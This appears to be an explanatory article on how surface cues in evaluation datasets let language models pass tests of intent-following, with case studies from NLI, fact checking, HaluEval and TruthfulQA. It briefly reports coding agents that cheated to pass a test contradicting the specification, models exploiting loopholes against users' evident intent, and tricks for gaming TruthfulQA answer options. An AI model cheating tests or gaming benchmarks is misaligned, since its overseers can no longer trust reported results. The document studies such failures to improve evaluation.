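# Surface cues that reveal where the literal and intended readings of an instruction differ

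## How a dataset can give away where wording and intent differ

Instructions to a language model rarely spell out everything their author wants, so a model that follows the words exactly can still produce the wrong result. To test whether a model follows the intent, researchers write items where the wording and the intent call for different responses, then count how often the model gives the intended one. If those items also look different from the rest of the dataset, for example because they are longer or more technical, a model can pass by reacting to those differences, and researchers can't tell this from its score.

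### Two readings of one instruction

The literal reading of an instruction is what its wording alone means. The intended reading is what the person giving it wants done, as they would confirm if they were well informed. The definition includes this condition because people often know too little about the material to see how following their instruction literally would affect it.

Suppose someone gives a model a table and asks it to "round every figure in this table to whole numbers." If the table contains basketball statistics, changing 27.4 points a game to 27 is fine. But if it contains clinical trial results, rounding would change a hazard ratio of 0.62 to 1. A hazard ratio compares how fast an event, such as a relapse, occurs in treated and untreated patients. Here, 0.62 means that treated patients relapse at 62% of the rate of untreated patients, while 1 would mean there is no difference.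 Rounding follows the instruction literally but makes a useful drug appear to have no effect.

The literal and intended readings call for the same response when the item uses the sports table, which makes it an agreeing item, but for different responses when it uses the trial table, which makes it a diverging item.

In their published rules, developers ask models to follow the intended reading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to consider underlying intent and context as well as literal wording. One of its examples of a misunderstood task is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who wants "a word that means happy" may want several, while a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. Departing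 from the wording can therefore also be a mistake, as when a model declines to round the basketball scores.

Instructions often fall short of what their author needs. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 records of people working with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Their running example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment, but the logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a plain retry charges customers twice. On 64 tasks of this kind, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received a partial instruction instead of a full specification.

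### Why diverging items tend to look hard

A surface cue is a feature, such as length, topic, phrasing or apparent difficulty, that predicts the right response without determining it. For example, medical vocabulary may predict that rounding is wrong if most of the medical tables in a dataset contain hazard ratios. The vocabulary doesn't make rounding wrong, since patients' ages in a trial table can be rounded. Researchers call a cue an annotation artifact when it comes from the way people wrote or collected the items.

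Apparent difficulty is the most worrying cue here because of who supplies the labels. The training data is labelled by a supervisor, who may be a person or a weaker model. A supervisor who understands a table can see that an instruction would damage it, and will usually reword the instruction on the spot ("everything except the ratios"). Differences between the literal and intended readings therefore tend to disappear from material the supervisor can check and survive in specialised or unfamiliar material, where nobody noticed them. Test writers strengthen this pattern. Someone looking for an instruction that misfires will choose a field where following the wording literally causes a mistake, then add enough context to show which reading is intended, which makes the item longer and more technical.

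Liu and colleagues' benchmark gives this some indirect support. A missed requirement in its software tasks tends to break something the agent can run, whereas one in its research tasks concerns things like ranges and controls and doesn't cause a crash. With partial instructions, the leading models kept 56% to 81% of their full-specification score on the software tasks but only 30% to 66% on the research tasks. These results are for agents, though a human supervisor reading the same deliveries would presumably notice as little. The research tasks were also harder even with every requirement written down, so difficulty and hidden divergence occur together in this benchmark as well.

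The literal and intended readings of an instruction can differ even when anyone could check the answer, as with "a word that means happy". But a dataset contains such items only if someone makes the effort to include them.

### A thousand items and two perfect rules

Suppose a laboratory collects 1,000 labelled items. Ordinary supervisors label the 900 that look easy, and the two readings agree on all of them. Specialists, who cost more, label the 100 that look hard, and the readings differ on all of them. Three rules that a model might learn from these items score as follows.

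| Rule | Correct on 900 easy-looking, agreeing items | Correct on 100 hard-looking, diverging items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the literal wording | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Follow the intent | 900 | 100 | 100% |
| Depart from the wording when the item looks hard | 900 | 100 | 100% |

The last rule in the table is a cue rule, meaning a learned rule that responds to a surface cue. It doesn't require understanding what anybody wants, yet it scores the same on these items as the rule the laboratory hoped for. Collecting 100,000 items in the same proportions would not break the tie, and neither would setting aside a fifth of the items as a test. Selectivity is how much more often a model gives the special response (here, departing from the wording) when it is called for than when it is not. Measuring it doesn't help either, because both rules depart from the wording on every diverging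 item and on no agreeing one. Without the specialists, the problem is worse, because all three rules score 100% on the 900 easy items alone.

In real datasets, the cue doesn't separate agreeing from diverging items perfectly, but a rule based on it can still score well. Suppose 10 of the agreeing items look hard and 10 of the diverging items look easy. The cue rule then gets 20 items wrong and scores 98%. Plain literalism scores 90%, so a model using the cue rule would appear to follow intent.

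The collection lacks the kind of item that would separate the two rules. If the model is given a trial table that contains only patients' ages, the cue rule wrongly leaves them unrounded. If it is asked for a word that means happy, the cue rule supplies exactly one. A dataset can separate the rules if its easy-looking and hard-looking items each include some whose readings agree and some whose readings diverge. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) formally defines a model as understanding intent if prompts with the same intent produce identical distributions of responses and prompts with different intents produce distinct ones. The paper acknowledges that this may be too exacting, since "three" and "3" are equally good answers to a sum. But because the definition compares prompts with one another, a cue rule fails it as soon as two prompts share an intent and differ in apparent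 difficulty.

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) addresses cases where a few labelled examples may not distinguish the intended rule from a misleading one, but a plain-language description of the task can. It turns such descriptions into extra training objectives.

### Shortcut learning

The cue rule is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A familiar example is an image classifier that recognises cows on pasture but misses them on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" well enough in training.

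Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that training set: going by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), and going by position. All three give the same answers on new pictures with the same arrangement, so those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

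Their explanation of why this happens is relevant to the 1,000 items. The usual training objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and what counts as simple depends on the network's design and earlier training. A convolutional network would not have taken the shortcut with the stars and moons, because its design makes position hard to use. So although "follow the intent" and "depart when it looks hard" fit the labels equally well, a model won't necessarily learn the second rule. A large language model trained on a good deal of text about hazard ratios might well learn to follow the intent, but the labels and the score can't show which rule it learned.

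### Learning the wrong rule, and passing with it

A surface cue in the training items lets a model learn the wrong rule, and a cue in the test items lets a model with the wrong rule pass. Removing the cue from the test alone will expose the wrong rule, but training will still produce it. If the cue is removed only from the training data, a model could still pass the test with a habit it picked up elsewhere, such as general caution around medical text.

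Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted a cue in training on purpose. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from running code. In one version, every factual question carried a tag resembling an entry number from a web index. The tag had no bearing on whether a search was needed. They then gave the agent school-level maths problems twice, with and without the tag. Without it the agent searched the web on 0.9% of the problems, and with it on 40.1%. Its accuracy barely moved, from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a test that scored only final answers would have missed the habit almost entirely. (Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, did cost about 12 points of accuracy on the same problems. Bad rules do not always stay hidden.)

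Tags suggesting computer code, planted in the maths questions, produced no comparable rise in needless code on factual questions. The agent had improved steadily at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only around a tool the agent has learned to use well. If that holds for instructions, which nobody has shown, better models would not be safer from cue rules. The experiment covers only the choice of a tool, and its cues were artificial and perfectly regular, but it does show that a shortcut can cause damage in a step that nobody scores.

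### Having the intended reading and acting on the other one

A model that flattens a hazard ratio may still have understood what the user wanted, as results from Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) suggest. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, they gave models a goal, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible, but also told them to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some gold rings". One ring arguably counts as "some", but it is almost certainly not what the user meant. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, whether it held ten objects or ten thousand. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it chose "more than one" every time, as did 10 of the other 13 models.

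That intent check is weaker than it looks, because the right answer was "more than one" on every item, so a model that always chose that option would also score 100%. Better evidence comes from a card game in the same study, where the payout depended on how the player grouped the terms in scoring rules of the form "A and B or C". Choi and colleagues presented each rule twice with the payouts swapped, so a model that always grouped the terms the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50, though well short of 100, so its reading of the same rule shifted with the payouts. It also scored 93% on unambiguous rules, which shows that it could follow the game.

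A tax version of the task is harder to interpret because many models predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay less, which left those models no conflict to exploit. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, mostly did not exploit loopholes. Choi and colleagues take no position on whether models truly represent beliefs about intent. Their scenarios also supply a motive for misreading that the rounding instruction lacks, so the study shows that a model can respond literally while correctly describing the user's intent, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

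In later work, *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) found the same gap without planting a rival goal. Kwon examined the internal activity of six open models as they read messages from people sharing something they had made. An opening clause indicated whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism, and the rest of the message was identical. A simple classifier trained on this activity recovered the sender's intent almost perfectly in all six models. Yet three of the models gave unrequested feedback to 35% to 43% of the people who wanted recognition. Kwon also ran a version in which the opening clause was deliberately worded to give the answer away. In that version, the classifier was perfect even at an early layer of the network. Without the giveaway wording, its accuracy at that layer fell to 74%, and it recovered the intent fully only at deeper layers.

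In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents received an instruction that named a goal (pass all the tests) and a means (follow the specification), but one test contradicted the specification. Some agents cheated to pass, and they rarely denied the contradiction in their reasoning. When the instruction stated which took priority, none cheated in 280 episodes.

Extra reasoning can push a model towards the literal reading. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied how long models think before deciding whether "some boys play" implies that not all of them do. In 30 of 40 open reasoning models, longer thinking made the reading of "some" or "or" more literal, and the same happened with GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4 moved the other way on "some". When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, models typically gave the everyday reading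 early on and dropped it later, so that reading was available to them even though they ended up rejecting it. Either reading is defensible in this experiment, so neither counts as an error.

This makes the 1,000 items a bigger problem. A model that can already produce both readings only needs to learn when to act on each one, and a rule based on whether the item looks hard would fit every label it is trained on.

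### Three countermeasures

Researchers have three main tools against surface cues. A partial-input baseline is a classifier that is given only part of each item, without the part that decides the answer. If it scores above chance, the visible part gives away the answer. The best-known baselines are given only the second of two sentences and predict whether it follows from the first. Adversarial filtering removes or replaces the items that a classifier predicts most easily, then retrains the classifier and repeats. A minimal pair is two items that differ by one small edit that reverses the correct response. For example, changing the heading of the trial table from "Results" to "Dummy data for page layout" makes it harmless to round 0.62 to 1.

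## Inference datasets solved without reading the premise

Partial-input baselines became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The answer is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. In 2018, two research groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, and these got about two thirds of the answers right on one of the field's most popular datasets, even though the task should in principle require comparing the two sentences.

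### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its premises are photo captions. Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, wrote three hypotheses for each caption: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. A successor, MultiNLI, added premises from fiction, letters and telephone speech.

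The workers therefore knew the label before they wrote the sentence, and the examples in the guidelines showed them a quick way to write one that fit. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors". The neutral sample had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found the same strategies throughout SNLI. Workers made a hypothesis true by replacing a specific word with a general one, neutral by adding a purpose, and false by changing the activity or negating it.

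Someone who writes diverging instruction items also starts from the response they need, so they are likely to develop habits too.

### Accuracy with half of each item missing

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and two-word sequences. In the same year Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten inference datasets. The table compares both classifiers with the majority baseline, which always gives the commonest label. (Poliak and colleagues' MultiNLI figures come from the development set, because the test labels weren't public.)

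| Dataset | Majority baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues' classifier beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset. On three of the five datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs, it did no better than the majority baseline. But it also did well on one dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another task using templates, scoring 86.6% without the premise, while the best published system had scored 80.6% with it.

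The equivalent test for instructions is to give a classifier only the material, without the instruction, and have it predict whether the item is diverging. On the 1,000 items in the previous section, such a classifier would score 100% if the material alone showed which items look hard. The baseline would be 90%, not 50%, because 900 of the 1,000 items are agreeing.

### Words, lengths and bad grammar

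Poliak and colleagues looked for giveaway words by counting how often each word appeared with each label. "Nobody" appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. "Sleeping" appeared in 108, of which 88% were contradictions, presumably because most photo captions describe people doing something, and a worker could contradict almost any of them by writing that the person was sleeping. Hypotheses containing "cat" were contradictions 84% of the time, which Gururangan and colleagues attributed to the many dogs in the original photos.

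Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifiers must have relied on many weak cues. This makes the dataset hard to repair. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a cue for those labels.

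Another of Poliak and colleagues' datasets leaks through grammar. A program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the replacements that changed the meaning often broke the grammar as well. In samples of 50 hypotheses, 88% of those the classifier had correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it had correctly called not entailed. An instruction dataset could leak in the same way if its writers produced the diverging items by editing ordinary ones and left them slightly odd.

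The second leak came from facts about the world rather than annotators' habits. The classifier could label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Similarly, a classifier shown a table of hazard ratios might predict, usually correctly, that rounding would do damage.

### When a correlation counts as an artifact

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between one feature and the label is an artifact. Its example is the word "amazing" in a film review. The word usually signals praise, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and judges the review by how its words combine.

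A task is called a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a particular word, helps predict the label. For a task with two labels, this means that p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. The rounding items fit this definition reasonably well, because the answer depends on the instruction, the numbers and the purpose together.

Gardner and colleagues model annotator bias as selective rejection. Suppose an author draws items from a supply in which half of those containing the word "patients" are diverging. The author discards each agreeing item that contains the word with probability r and draws again, and so keeps an average of 1 − r agreeing items for every diverging one. The diverging share among items with the word is therefore 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and 1 when the author rejects every agreeing item. Gardner and colleagues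 don't claim that people write datasets this way, only that the result looks similar.

Collecting more items from the same author doesn't help, because the share just gets closer to 1/(2 − r). Adding authors helps if their biases differ, but much less if they all read the same guidelines, as the SNLI workers did.

To find out whether a feature's correlation is larger than chance would produce, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test:

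z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of items with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have the label being tested, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature carried no information. The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so z is the difference between the observed and expected shares, measured in fluctuations of that size.

Suppose half of an instruction dataset is diverging, and "patients" appears in 60 items, 42 of them diverging. Then p̂ is 42/60 = 0.7 and the denominator is √(0.25/60) ≈ 0.065, so z is 0.2/0.065 ≈ 3.1. Chance alone would produce a share this high about once in a thousand tries. Under the rejection model, a share of 0.7 means the author discarded about 57% of the agreeing items that mentioned patients.

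Whether a z of 3.1 is high enough depends on how many features the researcher checks. Someone who tests a thousand words should expect about one to reach that level by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI and divided their significance threshold of 0.01 by that number, which requires a z of about 5. "Patients" would fail that test, but it would pass easily if it were the only word the researcher had suspected in advance.

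The z also depends on the size of the dataset. The same 70% share gives a z of 5.7 over 200 items but only 1.8 over 20. A small instruction test can therefore contain a strong cue that the formula doesn't detect, so a low z is weak evidence that the test is free of cues.

With a dataset as large as SNLI, the test picks up very slight biases. The words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which are common and lean only modestly toward that label, probably because workers added so many purposes. To see whether models had learned such biases, Gardner and colleagues gave them single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-scoring words. The difference was only 2 points for a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth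 of the size. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the words may affect a model's predictions differently in full sentences.

### The case against balancing everything

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing every feature removes either too little or too much. Such balancing is the obvious remedy if every single-feature correlation is an artifact.

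One example is a training set of four tiny reviews: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs too, for instance by adding a "very good" with a negative label, would prevent this but leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal from a dataset.

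Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that models should learn many of these correlations. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume they are. Likewise, an assistant would be worse at its job if it didn't already expect rounding to damage hazard ratios.

This objection is stronger for training data than for tests. A test author doesn't need to balance every combination. They can balance length, topic and apparent difficulty, and let the answer depend on the instruction and the material together. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some cues, and recommend putting more effort into large test sets and less into large training sets.

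They also suggest letting models abstain or ask a question, since a model that has to choose a label will use whatever cue is available. A sentiment classifier they tested labeled the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, though it could be praise or complaint. When an instruction's intent is unclear, the user may want the model to ask anyway.

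### A failed baseline does not prove a clean dataset

A dataset can have artifacts even when a partial-input baseline scores no better than chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the combination determines the label. If the premise has A, for example, the label is entailment when the hypothesis has B, neutral when it has D and contradiction when it has F. The other premise codes work the same way with the labels rearranged, so neither code word predicts the label by itself. A classifier that gets both sentences can still score 100% from the codes alone.

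Feng and colleagues then looked for a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model at the time, scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which means it solved about 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. For example, the noun "camera" helped it classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, because children in SNLI tend to smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable here, since real children smile at cameras too, but the classifier still labeled the pair without reading the full premise.

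Instruction items could easily have a cue of this kind. Suppose a test writer mismatches the tone of the instruction and the material in diverging items, for example by attaching a casual instruction to technical material, and matches them in agreeing items. If both tones and both kinds of material are equally common in diverging and agreeing items, neither the instruction nor the material alone reveals which type an item is. Only a classifier given both could find the mismatch.

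The score also depends on the classifier. On MultiNLI, fastText reached 53.9% from the hypothesis alone, and a later, larger model reached 61.7%. A partial-input baseline is therefore a lower bound on how well the label can be predicted from that part of the input.

Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is a cue that a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and only 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation and still rely on overlap elsewhere.

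McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set in which the overlap rule is right half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" shares all its important words with "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't entail it. The 30,000 pairs in HANS were made from templates and cover the general rule and two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis is either an unbroken run of words from the premise or a complete clause within it.

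BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS it was almost always right when the answer was entailment. When the answer was not entailment, its accuracy was 16% for general overlap, 4% for unbroken runs and 16% for clauses, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object. HANS is harder for people too, but crowd workers were right about equally often on both kinds of item (75% and 77%), so they were not using the overlap rule.

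The researchers then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra items built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and it scored close to 100% on every part of the test. This suggests that its earlier failures came from the training data and not from an inability to represent word order.

In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some item types out of the extra data. In one run, the extra data contained passive sentences that didn't entail their hypotheses but none that did. BERT's accuracy on passive sentences that did entail their hypotheses fell from 100% to 0%. Training had apparently replaced the rule that overlap means entailment with the rule that a passive premise means non-entailment. A similar repair for instructions could also replace one cue rule with another, for example if the extra medical tables all forbid rounding.

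### A successful baseline does not prove that models ignore the premise

The presence of a cue in a dataset does not prove that a model uses it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into Easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and Hard items, which it had not. They then tested three leading models that received both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

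The gap is consistent with that, but part of it might exist anyway, because some items are difficult for any classifier. The 72.7% is also evidence against it, because a model that used only the simple classifier's cues would get every Hard item wrong. These models must have been getting a good deal of information from the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They chose items that a simple classifier could already solve, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the answer changed. In one item, the original premise has a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. The new premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara. The hypothesis stays the same, so a model that relies on its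 cues will repeat its old answer.

RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, got 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right, against 91% on the ordinary test. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% for items that changed from neutral to entailment. So the model could answer correctly despite the cues most of the time, though apparently not always. The paper's title overstates this result, which comes from a single model trained on two related datasets.

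In a larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found that whether a model uses the premise depends on the dataset. They took items that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another random item. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, while models trained on an older and smaller inference dataset did so at least 97% of the time. Some reading-comprehension models were also above 95%, even though a classifier given only the question did very well on the same data. High accuracy from part of the input therefore didn't predict whether a model given the full input would use the cue.

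Elazar and colleagues also found that examples in a prompt can make the problem worse. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of MultiNLI items with no examples but on 62% with nine, while its ordinary accuracy improved. It may have picked up a cue from the examples, although they suspect that it had seen the dataset in training. Their test also can't detect a model that relies entirely on word overlap, because random sentences rarely share many words.

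Researchers now apply the same checks to AI judges that read the record of a failed agent run and decide which step caused the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) moves one cue within a record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that blaming the last step every time is almost always right on benchmarks where few failures have a real decisive step. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, replaying the run confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, annotators followed a labeling convention that could be predicted from the step's position. When the researchers scored only the confirmed failures, the accuracy of position-based rules fell close to chance.

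Labels for instructions whose literal and intended readings differ could have this problem wherever supervisors can't check what the user wanted. If supervisors settle doubtful cases by a rule of thumb such as "leave medical numbers alone", a model can learn the rule and agree with them perfectly.

### Fact checking and "not enough information"

A fact-checking model receives a claim and some evidence, and answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The last answer, "not enough information", resembles departing from the wording of an instruction, because both are special responses that are right only in some cases, and somebody has to construct those cases. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) studied how the way they are constructed affects what models learn.

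The easiest method is to replace the evidence with a placeholder indicating that there is none. Another is to attach a passage about something unrelated. A harder method is to find a passage that closely matches the claim but doesn't settle whether it is true, either by searching for similar wording or by taking sentences from a paper cited for the claim. Qiu and colleagues made versions of a scientific fact-checking dataset that had the same mix of labels and differed only in which method they used.

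They trained three language models on the placeholder version, five times each. All 15 models identified placeholder items perfectly, but none ever answered "not enough information" on the closely matching passages. For a stricter test, two annotators checked candidate items by hand, and the researchers set aside 54 whose evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. The table shows how many of these items one of the models, DeBERTa, recognised after different kinds of training.

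| "Not enough information" items used in training | Recognised, of the 54 checked items |
|---|---|
| Placeholders | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 22% |
| Closely matching passages found by search | 69% |
| Both kinds of closely matching passage | 77% |
| All five construction methods | 92% |

The placeholder-trained model gave the correct answer an average probability of only 1.3%. It had learned to treat "not enough information" as the label for an empty evidence field.

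Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose chat model. Without extra training, it recognised 96% of the 54 items. After fine-tuning on placeholders, which gave it a perfect cue, it recognised 1%, so it had stopped doing a task it could already do. This is the result that matters most for instructions, because current models often understand what a user wants before anyone trains them on diverging items.

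However, the 96% overstates how well the original model could tell when information was missing. It answered "not enough information" on 45% of a broader test where only 34.5% of items called for it. All 54 items had that answer, so overusing it could not lower the model's score on them. After fine-tuning on all five kinds of item, Qwen recognised fewer of the 54 (86%), but it used the answer about as often as it should and became much better at spotting refuted claims. A test made up only of diverging items would likewise inflate the score of a model that departs from the wording too often, so measuring selectivity requires agreeing items as well.

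Parts of the study are small. Fifty-four items can show a collapse from 96% to 1% but can't rank methods that differ by a few points. The researchers fine-tuned only one chat model, Qwen, and ran most of their experiments on one scientific dataset, though smaller tests on two sets of Wikipedia claims showed the same collapse.

Human checking didn't remove the surface cues either. The 54 items came from a pool of 195 that annotators had approved, in which the evidence averaged 217 words or word fragments. In another approved set, which took insufficient evidence from the same document as the real evidence, the average was 24. Simple features such as length and word overlap could almost completely separate the two sets, even though every item had a correct label. Annotators who confirm that each diverging instruction diverges will not notice if those instructions are, as a group, nine times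 as long as the rest.

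## TruthfulQA and the repeated repair of a leaking test

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often get wrong because of a myth or misconception. Researchers use it to check whether language models repeat the same falsehoods. Its creators repaired the multiple-choice version in January 2025, and another group repaired it again in September 2026, each time after someone showed how to find most of the right answers without reading the questions. The case is relevant here because the popular and true answers to a TruthfulQA question differ much as the literal and intended readings of an instruction can.

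### What TruthfulQA measures

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions in 38 categories. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that a model produces because people often write it. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

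TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by replying "I have no comment" every time. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. They prompted their best model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

The researchers did check for one kind of surface cue. They had kept 437 questions after discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the remaining ones might have confused models because of odd phrasing rather than myths. They turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. For example, "Where did fortune cookies originate?", which GPT-3 got wrong, became "Where did chocolate chip cookies originate?", which it got right. Larger models did better on the edited questions, so phrasing was probably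 not the main problem.

However, the edited questions did not become part of the benchmark, so a model that rejects anything resembling a popular belief can do well on TruthfulQA without knowing which beliefs are false. The check also covered only the questions, while the cues people later found were in the answers.

### Two tricks that work without the question

The multiple-choice options came from reference answers that the researchers had written for grading free-form replies. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) explains that many of these deliberately paraphrased each other, to cover the different ways a model might phrase its answer. The original test measured the probability a model gave to each option separately. Later users showed models all the options at once, so a model could compare them.

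*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) described two tricks that exploit this. One is to eliminate any option that implies another, since only one option can be correct. For a question about the real meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", one option is smoking weed and another is smoking marijuana. They mean the same thing, so both must be wrong, which leaves two of the four options.

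The other trick is to pick the odd one out. One question is about what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake. In five of the six options you fall in, drown, die or fall in love with yourself. The correct answer is the remaining option, in which nothing happens.

Turner went through 256 questions and found only 37 on which neither trick helped. Using whichever trick left fewer options and guessing among them would in theory score 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. According to a note in the post, the 79.6% may be slightly too high because Turner's labelling of the questions had a logical flaw. The procedure scored 66.6% when Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks with the question hidden. GPT-4 had scored 60% at its release with the question visible.

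Turner and Kurzeja found a simpler cue, answer length, in HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations, meaning plausible but made-up claims. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT generate the false answers and then selected the difficult ones, but these were still much longer than the true ones. On the question-answering part, a rule that calls every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5. Length alone also gives 82.6% accuracy on the dialogue part and 67.4% on summaries. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found similar length patterns across HaluEval's tasks.

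An instruction test could have this cue if it asks models to choose between two finished responses. The intended response to the rounding request might add a sentence explaining why the hazard ratios still have their decimals, while the literal response is just the rounded table. A model could then pass by choosing the longer response.

### Two options instead of many

After reading a draft of Turner's post, the TruthfulQA team released a version with one correct and one incorrect option per question. They chose the incorrect option by hand to express the relevant myth, and matched it to the correct one in format and length where possible. With only two options, a model can't find the answer by picking the odd one out or eliminating paraphrases.

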